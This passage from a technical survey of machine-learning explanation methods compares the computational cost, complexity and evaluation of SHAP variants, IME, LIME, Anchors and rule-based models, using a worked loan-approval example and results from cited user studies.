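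EXPLAIN gives zero to all three features of the loan applicant with A (a stable job), B (low debt) and C because it makes so few queries. It queries only her own application and three versions with one answer changed, and all three rejections are among the four inputs it leaves out. IME examines all subsets of features, so it uses all eight inputs and recovers her Shapley values.

A correct answer takes only four extra calls here, but the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, from 1,024 for 10 features to about a billion for 30. At one millisecond per subset, 30 features would take 12 days, and filling in the hidden features from 100 background rows would increase that to more than three years.

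Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, avoid this growth by sampling. To estimate the contribution of feature $i$, their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Put the features in a random order and draw a random second input.
2. Build a mixed input that has the applicant's values for $i$ and every feature before it, and the second input's values for the rest.
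3. Build another mixed input that also takes $i$ from the second input.
4. Run the model on both and record the difference.

The average of the differences approaches the Shapley value. For example, suppose the order is A, C, B and the second input has no advantages. When the algorithm estimates C's contribution, the first mixed input has a stable job and a guarantor, and the other has only a stable job. The model approves the one with the guarantor and rejects the other, so the difference is 1.

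The number of samples needed for an error below $e$ is about

$$m = \frac{Z^2\sigma^2}{e^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the differences and $Z$ depends on the required confidence. For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case, $\sigma^2 = 1$. This figure doesn't depend on the number of features, so the total cost grows in proportion to that number instead of exponentially. Halving the permitted error quadruples the cost.

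Real variances are lower. The highest that Štrumbelj and Kononenko found for any feature, across 23 datasets and eight kinds of model, was 0.44. For our loan applicant the variances are about 0.08 for A and B and 0.16 for C, so the same accuracy takes about 21,000 samples in total, or 42,000 calls. The loan model has only eight possible inputs, though, so eight calls would cover them all. With up to 21 yes/no features, running the model on every possible input takes fewer calls than sampling does in the worst case.

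Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time. The exception was a heart-disease dataset with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted model took over an hour.

Robnik-Šikonja reports that EXPLAIN and IME mostly produce similar explanations in practice, because real datasets seldom contain equally strong redundant features. He recommends comparing the two on a sample of cases and using EXPLAIN if they agree. This is a sensible way to save time, but it is riskier for lending rules, which often include alternative grounds for approval. The sample should therefore include applicants who meet more than one of these grounds.

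His software's default settings for IME allow an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, which takes about 1,500 samples per feature in the worst case, 43 times fewer than the stricter target. But A's true value for our applicant is 0.083, so an error of 0.05 would be more than half of it.

### KernelSHAP: a regression over feature sets

KernelSHAP also samples feature sets, but it estimates all the contributions together. As Sarpong and Commey set out, it fits a weighted sum to the values $v(S)$, the average outputs when only the features in $S$ are known. A set of $s$ out of $d$ features has the weight

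$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so KernelSHAP makes the sum match their values exactly. If the regression includes every set, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

The loan model is small enough to check this by hand. With three features, each of the six remaining sets has weight 1/3. Relative to the starting average of 5/8, knowing only A adds 1/8, and leaving out only A does not lower the prediction. The regression therefore pulls A's coefficient towards both 1/8 and 0, whose midpoint is 1/16. The midpoints for B and C are 1/16 and 3/16. The three midpoints add up to 5/16, but the coefficients have to add up to 3/8, so the regression raises each one by 1/48, giving 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24, as before.

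With more features, the weights become very unequal. For 10 features, a set of one feature weighs 70 times as much as a set of five, so a sample that includes the smallest and largest sets covers much of the total weight. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that, if the model's outputs are bounded, on the order of $d(\log d)^4$ queries are enough for KernelSHAP's error to follow a simple sampling formula. For LeverageSHAP, a variant that draws the sets differently, $d(\log d)^2$ is enough. Both expressions grow far more slowly than $2^d$. With 30 features they come to about 4,000 and 350, but these are not recommended sample sizes because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

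Each query can involve many calls to the model, because KernelSHAP fills in the hidden features from background data. With 2,000 feature sets and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 200,000 calls. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) gives KernelSHAP's complexity as the square of the number of features, but that can only be a rough guide, since the user chooses how many feature sets and background rows to use.

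Grouping features also reduces the number of model calls. A bank could group 20 features into five blocks, such as income, debts and employment, and compute exact values from 32 sets. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* notes that exact enumeration may be preferable when there are only a few major blocks. The bank would then know how much the debts block contributed, but not how much each feature within it did.

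### TreeSHAP: steps instead of calls

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives TreeSHAP's worst-case running time as $O(TLD^2)$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. Applying the Shapley formula directly to the same trees would take $O(TLd\,2^d)$ time, where $d$ is the number of features. For 100 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each and 20 features, $TLD^2$ is about 230,000 and $TLd\,2^d$ is about 134 billion.

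TreeSHAP's complexity formula doesn't include the number of features. A tree of depth 6 tests at most six features on any path, and the others can't affect the prediction there. TreeSHAP uses this structure to reduce computation, but KernelSHAP can't, because it only has access to the model's inputs and outputs. Deep trees take longer to explain because the number of leaves can double with each level and $D^2$ also grows.

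Later algorithms made running time less dependent on tree depth. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one factor of $D$. FastTreeSHAP v2 does too, but first stores up to $2^D$ numbers per leaf, which is 64 at depth 6 and over a million at depth 20.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use a different formula for the Shapley value. Imagine that each of the other features is known with probability $p$. For our loan applicant, revealing C then raises the average output by

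$$\frac{3}{8} - \frac{p}{4} - \frac{p^2}{8},$$

and the average of this expression over all $p$ from 0 to 1 is 5/24, C's Shapley value. In a tree ensemble the expression is always a polynomial, and a standard technique called Gauss–Legendre quadrature can integrate a polynomial exactly from a few well-chosen points. Eight points are enough if no path tests more than 16 different features. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight also reached the limit of the computer's precision on deeper trees, so in practice the number of points doesn't have to grow with depth.

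These formulas apply to the path-dependent variant, whose values can differ between two trees that compute the same function. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge this fault but say the variant remains the most widely used because it is efficient. The interventional variant takes more computation because it compares applicants with background rows. If it handles every pair separately, explaining $n$ applicants with $m$ background rows takes time proportional to $n \times m$.

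*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reduced this to roughly $n + m$ with an algorithm called Woodelf. For each leaf, Woodelf records which tests on the path to that leaf a row would pass. Rows with the same pattern of passes and failures affect the calculation in the same way, so Woodelf can count them instead of processing each one separately. A leaf of the loan tree has at most three tests above it, so even millions of applicants form at most eight patterns per leaf.

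### Anchors: the cost depends on the threshold

The computation Anchors needs depends on how many rules it tests and how many samples it draws for each. It uses a beam search, which keeps the best few rules at each length and extends them by one condition. With 20 features and a beam of two, it tests 20 rules with one condition and up to 38 with two, while a full search would test all 190 pairs.

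*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) explains that Anchors limits the sampling with a multi-armed bandit algorithm. This algorithm gives most of the samples to rules that could still be the best and soon drops the poor ones.

The number of samples needed depends on how close a rule's true precision is to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95 and a rule such as "has a guarantor" has a true precision of 1, then 59 samples are enough to be 95% confident that its precision is above the threshold. All 59 would give the same decision, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the precision were exactly 0.95. If the true precision is 0.96, the same confidence takes about a thousand samples. Explanations for two applicants can therefore take very different amounts of time to compute, even with the same model and settings.

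### Greedy and optimal trees

Reading a decision tree takes at most one comparison per level and no further model calls. Most of the computation happens in training, when a greedy algorithm such as CART sorts the rows by each feature and chooses the best split at each node. This takes about $dn\log n$ steps per level for $d$ features and $n$ rows, or around 200,000 steps for 20 features and 1,000 rows.

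Finding the best tree overall is much harder. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing a tree that identifies objects with the fewest tests on average is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it can take exponential time.

Finding an optimal rule list is similarly hard. With 100 candidate rules, there are about 94 million ordered lists of four. CORELS, which Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2017, finds the list that minimizes training error plus a penalty for each rule. It builds lists from the top and remembers the best one so far. If the first rules of a list already make so many mistakes that no continuation could beat the best list, it discards every list that begins that way. This often removes most of the search, though the worst case is still exponential. The result is optimal only among lists made from the candidate rules.

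The extra search matters when no single feature is useful on its own. If a model approves applicants who have exactly one of A and B, splitting first on either feature doesn't improve the tree's predictions, so a greedy algorithm may stop immediately. An optimal search would find the four-leaf tree that matches the model exactly.

### One applicant or ten thousand

Some methods need one computation for the whole model, and others need a new one for each prediction. The table uses a model with 20 features and the settings from the examples above. The surrogate is a TREPAN-style tree with 15 splits and 1,000 queries per split.

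| Method and settings | Calls for one applicant | Calls for 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or rule list as the model | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate tree | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Partial dependence, 1,000 rows and 20 grid points | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| EXPLAIN, five values per feature | 100 | 1 million |
| LIME, 5,000 versions | 5,000 | 50 million |
| Anchors, 58 rules with 100 samples each on average | 5,800 | 58 million |
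| KernelSHAP, 2,000 sets and 100 background rows | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| IME, 65,000 samples per feature | 2.6 million | 26 billion |
| Exact Shapley values, 100 background rows | 105 million | 1 trillion |
| TreeSHAP | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for TreeSHAP exclude its arithmetic, which takes about 2.3 billion steps for 10,000 applicants with the 100 trees described above. The settings in the KernelSHAP and IME rows don't guarantee equal accuracy, since only IME's was calculated from a stated error.

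### Which explanations are hard for which models

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps the best possible algorithm needs grows with the size of the problem. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm needs at most a fixed power of the input size, such as $d^3$ steps for an input of size $d$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems.

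#P is the corresponding class for counting solutions. Asking whether the loan model approves anyone is a problem of the first kind, while asking how many kinds of applicant it approves is a counting problem. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

Shapley values involve counting because they add up to the difference between an output and the average output. Our applicant's output is 1 and her values add up to 3/8, so the average is 5/8, which means the model approves five of the eight possible applicants. Any fast algorithm for exact Shapley values would therefore also be a fast way to count approvals, and counting them is #P-hard for many kinds of model.

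The table combines results for exact explanations of one prediction, assuming independent features. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's decision, like an anchor with a precision of 1.

| Model | Shapley values for a score | Shapley values for a decision | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial | #P-complete | Polynomial |
| One decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
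| Ensemble of trees | Polynomial | #P-hard | Harder than NP-complete |
| Additive, few values per feature | Polynomial | #P-complete | Polynomial |
| Additive with neural components, unrestricted inputs | #P-complete | #P-complete | At least as hard as NP |
| Neural network | NP-hard or worse | NP-hard or worse | Harder than NP-complete |

"Harder than NP-complete" refers to a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, which contains NP and which researchers believe to be larger.

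Shapley values are easier to compute for an ensemble's score than for its decision because of how the ensemble combines its trees. An ensemble that predicts a loss in dollars adds up the outputs of its trees, and the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so an algorithm can explain each tree separately. It can't do this if the trees vote and the model reports only the winning class, because one tree's vote matters only when the others are nearly tied. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Shapley values are intractable for ensembles that vote. A bank can avoid the problem by explaining the ensemble's score instead of its decision.

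Their results also depend on how SHAP fills in the hidden features. If the data distribution is a finite dataset, computing the interventional version for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but computing the conditional version is NP-hard. The interventional version can be computed for each background row separately and then averaged. The conditional version averages only the rows that match the applicant's known values, and those rows change with every set of features.

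*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up one curve per feature, which people generally regard as easy to interpret. When the model outputs a score, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average. When the model outputs a decision, computing the Shapley value requires counting how many combinations of features push the total over the threshold, which is #P-complete.

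Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that rounding makes exact explanations easier to compute when each feature has only a few possible values. For example, suppose a scorecard has 30 yes/no questions and whole-number points that add up to at most 1,000. An algorithm can go through the questions one at a time and record how many combinations of answers reach each total. This takes about 30,000 additions, whereas there are a billion combinations to list. Coarser rounding needs fewer additions, but it also changes the model slightly.

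Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that explaining the decisions of a tree ensemble is computationally hard even if every tree has a small fixed size. If the ensemble has only a few trees, however, several kinds of explanation take polynomial time, even if the trees are large. An ensemble of linear models is hard to explain even if it contains only two.

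Hardness affects SHAP and Anchors differently. IME's sampling needs the same number of samples to estimate a Shapley value to within 0.01 however many features there are, so useful estimates are possible even though computing exact values is #P-hard. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient reason for a single prediction that is within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. Anchors can still return a short rule quickly, but it can't guarantee that no much shorter rule exists.

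The problem is hard partly because adding a true condition can lower a rule's precision. For example, the loan model approves an applicant with a stable job, high debt and a guarantor. The empty rule has a precision of 5/8, but the rule "high debt" has only 1/2, because applicants with high debt need a guarantor. An algorithm that removes unnecessary conditions one by one can therefore stop too early.

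This problem disappears when the precision is averaged over all applicants. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that knowing more features never lowers the average, so a simple procedure works. It starts with all the features and drops each one if the average stays above the threshold. For the loan model with a threshold of 0.8, dropping A leaves an average precision of 0.875, dropping B as well leaves 0.8125, and dropping C too would leave 0.53. The procedure therefore keeps only C. For a fixed dataset, it takes polynomial time for any model we can query. It shows which features decide most cases, but the result may not hold for a particular applicant.

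### Measured times

In 2021, Bodria and colleagues timed several methods on two datasets, one for predicting high incomes and one for German credit risk. XGBoost and CatBoost are libraries that train ensembles of trees. The times are approximate seconds per explanation.

| Dataset and model | SHAP algorithm | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | LinearSHAP | 0.001 | 0.1 |
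| Income, XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Income, CatBoost | KernelSHAP | 3 | 0.2 |
| Credit, logistic regression | LinearSHAP | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| Credit, XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Credit, CatBoost | KernelSHAP | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Anchors took about two seconds for each credit model. On the income data, it took about two seconds for logistic regression and five for XGBoost. The last SHAP time deserves less weight than the others because it is surprisingly short for an algorithm that needs many model calls and is identical to TreeSHAP's time in the row above.

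Long inputs are still a problem for methods that only query the model. Mozolewski and colleagues tried to explain neural networks on 43 time-series datasets, in which every time step is a feature. Within their time budget, they obtained rules from LIME on 28 datasets, from KernelSHAP on 27 and from Anchors on 25.

Algorithms for explaining tree models have become much faster since 2021. Woodelf explained three million rows, using five million background rows and 127 features, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. Woodelf's time on the ordinary processor is 54 microseconds per row, whereas LIME, at 0.1 seconds per row, would need three and a half days for the same dataset. This speed gives a bank less reason to accept the path-dependent variant's inconsistent values to save time.

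The path-dependent variant has also become faster. Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP on 12 XGBoost models, and XGBoost's developers have merged it into their library. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a further average speedup of about five times on a graphics processor. But when both methods used eight points, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was faster in two of the 18 tests, both on forests explained in batches of 64 rows, so which algorithm is faster can depend on batch size even when both compute the same values.

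### Is LIME faster than SHAP?

Bodria and colleagues call SHAP "the most efficient" of the methods they timed, followed by LIME. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, write that LIME is "much faster than SHAP especially with tree-based models". "SHAP" refers to several algorithms, so the two statements don't necessarily contradict each other.

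LinearSHAP was faster than LIME in both of Bodria and colleagues' tests because a linear model's Shapley values can be computed directly from its coefficients. KernelSHAP was about 15 times slower than LIME on the income data, which is consistent with the number of times it calls the model. TreeSHAP was slower than LIME on one XGBoost model and 15 times faster on the other. The overall finding that SHAP is fastest therefore depends on how many of the tested models had a specialised SHAP algorithm.

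Salih and colleagues give no timings for their claim and don't name the SHAP algorithm behind it. The claim is plausible for KernelSHAP but most misleading for tree-based models, because TreeSHAP was designed for them. For a bank with an XGBoost model, the relevant comparison is between LIME and the current version of TreeSHAP, both run on the bank's own model and the same number of applicants. If the comparison uses the interventional variant of TreeSHAP, it should also state the number of background rows.

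## Fidelity, stability and comprehensibility: what the four criteria leave out

An explanation method can do at least as well as LIME on all four criteria and still produce worthless explanations. Suppose a method ignores the model and prints a random weight for each feature. Its output has the same form as LIME's, so it has the same expressive power. Neither method uses anything inside the model, so both have zero translucency. The random method is more portable because it accepts any model with features and doesn't need probabilities, and it takes less computation because it makes no model calls.

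The four criteria describe the kind of output a method produces and what the method requires. They don't cover fidelity, stability, consistency, explanation size or comprehensibility, which are properties of the explanations themselves. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) warn in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that papers often use one of these terms for different quantities, or different terms for the same quantity, so it matters which formula a paper uses.

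### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. If an explanation $g$ gives its own prediction for every input, the simplest measure is the share of $n$ inputs on which it agrees with the model $f$:

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\bigr].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't. For models that return a score, the share of variance that $g$ explains serves the same purpose.

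Our loan model approves an applicant if (A and B) or C, where A is a stable job, B is low debt and C is a guarantor. The equal-weight linear fit, $0.25A + 0.25B + 0.75C$, explains 73% of the variance. Suppose the random program happens to print the same weights in the wrong order, with 0.75 for A and 0.25 for each of the others. That sum explains only 20%. With an approval threshold of 0.5, the correct weights match the model's decision for all eight kinds of applicant, and the shuffled weights match it for six. Approving everyone would match it for five, so a fidelity score means little without a baseline like this.

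Accuracy instead compares the explanation's predictions with the true outcomes. If a model predicts correctly for 90% of borrowers and a surrogate agrees with it on 90%, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on where the two disagree. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Molnar notes that low accuracy is acceptable when the model itself is inaccurate and the aim is to explain it.

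### Comparing fidelity across forms

The formula works for a surrogate tree because the tree makes a prediction for every input. The one-test surrogate "approve if C, otherwise reject" has a fidelity of 7/8. The anchor "has a guarantor" predicts approval for the half of applicants who have one and makes no prediction for the rest. The surrogate makes the same correct predictions for applicants with a guarantor, and its fidelity is lower than the anchor's precision of 1 only because it also makes predictions for everyone else.

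A SHAP explanation does not predict the model's output for any other case. For the applicant with all three advantages, the Shapley values of 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24 only divide the gap between the model's output for her and the average output. Chen and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to keep the features with high attributions, reset the others to baseline values and run the model. The prediction then comes from the model, and the attributions only determine which features keep their original values.

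Removal tests do not require a prediction. Bodria and colleagues used one called faithfulness, which removes the important features step by step and calculates the correlation between the effect of each removal on the model and the attributions. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

But a removal test can penalise correct values. Suppose we set the same applicant's features to 0 one after another, starting with the guarantor, which has the largest Shapley value. Removing the guarantor changes nothing, because her job and low debt still secure the loan. Removing her job next reverses the decision, and removing her low debt has no further effect. These effects have a correlation of −0.5 with her exact Shapley values.

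### The SHAP fidelity score

Bodria and colleagues calculated both measures on 50 test records for each model. These are the averages for the German credit data.

| Model | LIME fidelity | SHAP fidelity | Anchors fidelity | LIME faithfulness | SHAP faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.984 | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.821 | 0.802 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
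| CatBoost | 0.979 | 0.670 | 0.620 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

LIME has the highest fidelity for all three models, while SHAP has higher faithfulness for two of them. However, the two methods' fidelity scores measure different things. LIME fits a surrogate whose predictions one can compare with the model's. SHAP has no surrogate, so Bodria and colleagues trained a classifier on the sum of each record's SHAP values and scored that classifier instead.

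On the loan model, the Shapley values add up to 3/8 for every approved applicant and −5/8 for every rejected one. A classifier that applies any threshold between these two numbers to the sum would therefore have a fidelity of 1. Exact SHAP values also allow a fidelity of 1 for any model that decides by comparing a score with a threshold, because they add up to the score minus a constant. A lower fidelity must come from errors in the SHAP values or from the extra classifier. On the income data, SHAP's fidelity for logistic regression was only 0.613. LinearSHAP calculates the values for that model directly from its coefficients, so the extra classifier is the more likely cause.

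The score also doesn't depend on how SHAP divides the total among the features. A program that split the 3/8 at random between job, debt and guarantor would get the same fidelity as SHAP. Bodria and colleagues suggest that the low scores for CatBoost may mean SHAP is not good at explaining that kind of ensemble, but this measure can't show that.

### Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs or between repeated runs. Bodria and colleagues measure the first kind with a Lipschitz constant,

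$$L_x = \max_{x' \in N_x} \frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'} \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert},$$

where $e_x$ is the explanation for input $x$ and $N_x$ is a set of similar inputs. A high value means low stability. Chen and colleagues also describe max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert e_{x'} - e_x \rVert.$$

Unlike a limit on $L_x$, a limit on this quantity still allows a sudden jump between two almost identical applicants, because the quantity is not divided by the distance between the inputs.

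Molnar considers high stability always desirable, except where a small change in the input also changes the prediction strongly. The loan model suggests another exception. If the applicant with all three advantages loses her guarantor, the model still approves her, but her Shapley values change from 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24 to 7/24, 7/24 and −5/24. Both measures are therefore about 0.51 when we compare her with applicants who differ from her in one answer. The change is correct, because the approval now depends on her job and low debt. A program that printed the same weights for everyone would be perfectly stable but wouldn't show this change.

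Bodria and colleagues calculated $L_x$ on 30 test records per model. For XGBoost on the income data, the averages were 2.17 for SHAP, 10.16 for LIME and 26.53 for Anchors. On the credit data they were 38.43, 26.08 and 121.40, so SHAP was more stable than LIME on one dataset and less stable on the other. Comparisons between methods are doubtful because $L_x$ depends on the units of the explanation. Multiplying all of a method's weights by ten makes $L_x$ ten times as large without changing the features' relative weights. Anchors returns rules, which someone has to convert into numbers before applying the formula.

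LIME and KernelSHAP give different weights across runs on the same input when they draw random samples. The variance of each weight across runs is a suitable measure of this instability. $L_x$ can't measure it because the distance between identical inputs is zero. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical, but the resulting weights may be as far from the exact ones as before.

### Consistency between models

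Consistency is how similar the explanations are for two models that were trained on the same task and make similar predictions. Molnar gives no formula, but for explanations in the form of numbers one can average the difference over $n$ inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert E(f, x_i) - E(f', x_i) \rVert.$$

Here $E(f, x_i)$ is the explanation of model $f$ for input $x_i$, and lower values mean higher consistency.

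High consistency is not always desirable, because two models can reach similar predictions from different features. Molnar calls this the Rashomon effect. Suppose that in a bank's data everyone with a stable job also has a high income, and nobody else does. One model approves applicants with a stable job, and another approves those with a high income. They agree on everyone in the data, but the correct explanation is a stable job for the first model and a high income for the second.

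Interventional SHAP does this. Conditional SHAP, which averages over people who share the known values, splits the credit equally between job and income for both models. This is perfectly consistent, but it hides something a bank replacing one model with the other needs to know: the models would disagree about a new applicant with a high income and no stable job. If both models relied on the same feature, however, large differences between their explanations would indicate a poor method.

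### Explanation size and comprehensibility

Explanation size is the number of parts in an explanation, such as non-zero weights, conditions in a rule or leaves of a tree. It is easy to calculate but only comparable between explanations of the same form, because a weight isn't necessarily as easy to read as a condition. It also ignores what the features mean. Most people will find a rule about income clearer than a rule of the same length about the logarithm of income divided by debt.

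Comprehensibility is how well people understand an explanation. Molnar calls it "the elephant in the room" because it is extremely important but hard to define and measure. Besides counting size, researchers can test whether people are able to predict the model's output, an ability called simulatability. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and guesses the output. The score over $N$ guesses $u_k$ is

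$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[u_k = f(x_k)\bigr],$$

which is the fidelity formula with a person's guesses in place of the explanation's predictions. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts what happens after a change to the input, or looks for a change that would reverse the decision.

### Precision at equal coverage

Anyone who applies a local explanation to new cases needs to know which cases it covers. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that an anchor makes this clear and LIME's weights do not. LIME's two local fits for the applicant with all three advantages illustrate the problem. When each changed answer halves a version's weight, the fit predicts all eight kinds of applicant correctly with a threshold of 0.5. When each changed answer cuts the weight to a tenth, the intercept alone is about 0.68, so the fit approves everyone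 and is wrong about three kinds. Both fits rank the features in the same order, and neither shows where it stops being reliable.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with an early version of Anchors, which looked for the shortest rule that reached the required precision. They trained ensembles of 400 trees to predict whether people had high incomes and whether hospital patients would be readmitted. They generated explanations on one set of cases and applied them to another. LIME's explanations have no stated coverage, so they assumed each one covers all cases within some distance of the case it explains. They varied this distance for LIME and the precision threshold for Anchors to compare the methods at equal coverage.

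Anchors had higher precision than LIME at every level of coverage on both datasets. LIME did particularly badly on the hospital data, whose larger number of features made distance a poorer guide to similarity. When Ribeiro and colleagues combined several explanations, Anchors kept its higher precision and covered more cases. Simple anchors covered 65% of the income cases and 81% of the hospital cases with high precision.

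The experiment had no human participants, and the experimenters supplied the assumption about LIME's coverage themselves. They also acknowledged that the two models behaved simply over much of the input space, which favours Anchors. The loan model gives the opposite result, because the wider LIME fit is right about every applicant, while the anchor "has a guarantor" covers only half of them.

### Rule length depends on the model

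Anchors doesn't always return short rules. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) ran it on single decision trees, random forests and LightGBM ensembles. They used five-fold cross-validation, explained 100 sampled cases per fold and kept the usual precision threshold of 0.95. The table gives the average number of conditions per rule for six of their 14 datasets, with coverage in brackets.

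| Dataset | Decision tree | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 3.1 (27%) | 4.8 (7%) | 52.0 (1%) |
| Australian credit | 1.0 (51%) | 2.5 (22%) | 35.6 (2%) |
| Taiwanese credit | 2.1 (52%) | 1.6 (61%) | 142.0 (1%) |
| High incomes | 3.3 (26%) | 3.1 (36%) | 93.6 (1%) |
| Congressional votes | 1.2 (50%) | 2.2 (42%) | 14.8 (5%) |
| Autism screening | 1.6 (11%) | 2.5 (8%) | 1.6 (11%) |

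For trees and random forests, the average rule had fewer than five conditions on every dataset that Anchors could handle. For LightGBM, the average was about 15 or more on all but one. Takemura and Inoue suggest that Anchors had to make its rules more specific to meet the precision threshold. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since on the German credit data they extracted about 13,500 candidate rules from the random forest but only 365 from LightGBM.

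With 100 cases per fold, a rule with 1% coverage applies to a single case, presumably the one it explains, so its precision is automatically 1. Ribeiro and colleagues had already described such an anchor as perfectly precise but useless.

Takemura and Inoue's method selects rules that already exist in the ensemble. For LightGBM on the German credit data, its rules had an average of 2.8 conditions and covered 31% of cases, but their precision was only 0.86. They also ran PyXAI, a library that uses logic solvers to find rules that guarantee a tree model's decision. Requiring this guarantee makes the rules longer and reduces their coverage. For the random forest on the Taiwanese data, PyXAI's rules had 43 conditions and covered 4% of cases, while Anchors' rules had fewer than two conditions and covered 61% with a precision of 0.99.

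### Asking people to predict the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, fixed several faults in earlier simulation tests. Some of those tests showed people the explanation of the case they had to predict, which can give away the answer because LIME displays the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal used different cases for learning and testing, measured each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations, and included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. They also required an answer every time, which matters for Anchors because its users would otherwise do well by answering only when a narrow rule applied.

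The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. On income data, they correctly predicted about 71% of the model's outputs before seeing explanations. LIME raised this by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±8.8) and Anchors by 5.0 (±8.6). On film reviews, the students started at 63%, and neither LIME's gain of 1.0 point nor Anchors' gain of 1.7 was significant.

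Hase and Bansal report ten gains by method and data type, and only LIME's gain on income data is significant. Its p-value was 0.014, and ten independent tests of useless methods would produce at least one p-value that low about 13% of the time. The results also don't show that LIME is better than Anchors, because the uncertainty in the difference between their gains is about twice the difference. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in counterfactual tests.

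In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 24 people LIME explanations and 22 people SHAP explanations of a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. All participants had experience in machine learning or data science. The researchers hid the feature names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about housing. The SHAP group scored 13.7 on comprehension and 5.6 on prediction, and the LIME group scored 11.4 and 6.4. Neither difference was significant. Jalali and colleagues conclude that the two methods are equally comprehensible, but a study of 46 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

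SHAP users understood a clear-cut case better than LIME users did, but their score fell from 8.2 to 5.6 for a case near the boundary between classes. Jalali and colleagues then added explanations of misclassified and counterfactual examples. The share of correct predictions rose from 42% to 65% with LIME and from 34% to 52% with SHAP. Guessing would get about a third right. LIME's overall prediction score was now significantly higher than SHAP's, although the shares of correct predictions did not differ significantly. Participants answered the same questions about the same homes both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

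Part of the difference between the methods came from how the software displayed their results. LIME gave ranges for the features, such as "below 0.26", while SHAP users struggled to find a threshold. SHAP's plots also changed scale between cases, so a long bar could represent a tiny contribution. A better plot could keep the scale constant without changing the Shapley values.

### Rules or weights?

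Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested the two forms on a larger group of 340 participants, who predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Some saw a linear surrogate's weights, some saw a surrogate tree with two or three levels, and some saw a mixture. Both surrogates agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, so a difference in fidelity can't explain the results. Participants practised with the explanation, then answered some questions with it on the screen and others from memory. The table shows the significant differences between weights and rules.

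| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, predict the output with the explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine, predict the output from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Wine, change one feature to reverse the output | 43.6% | 26.8% |

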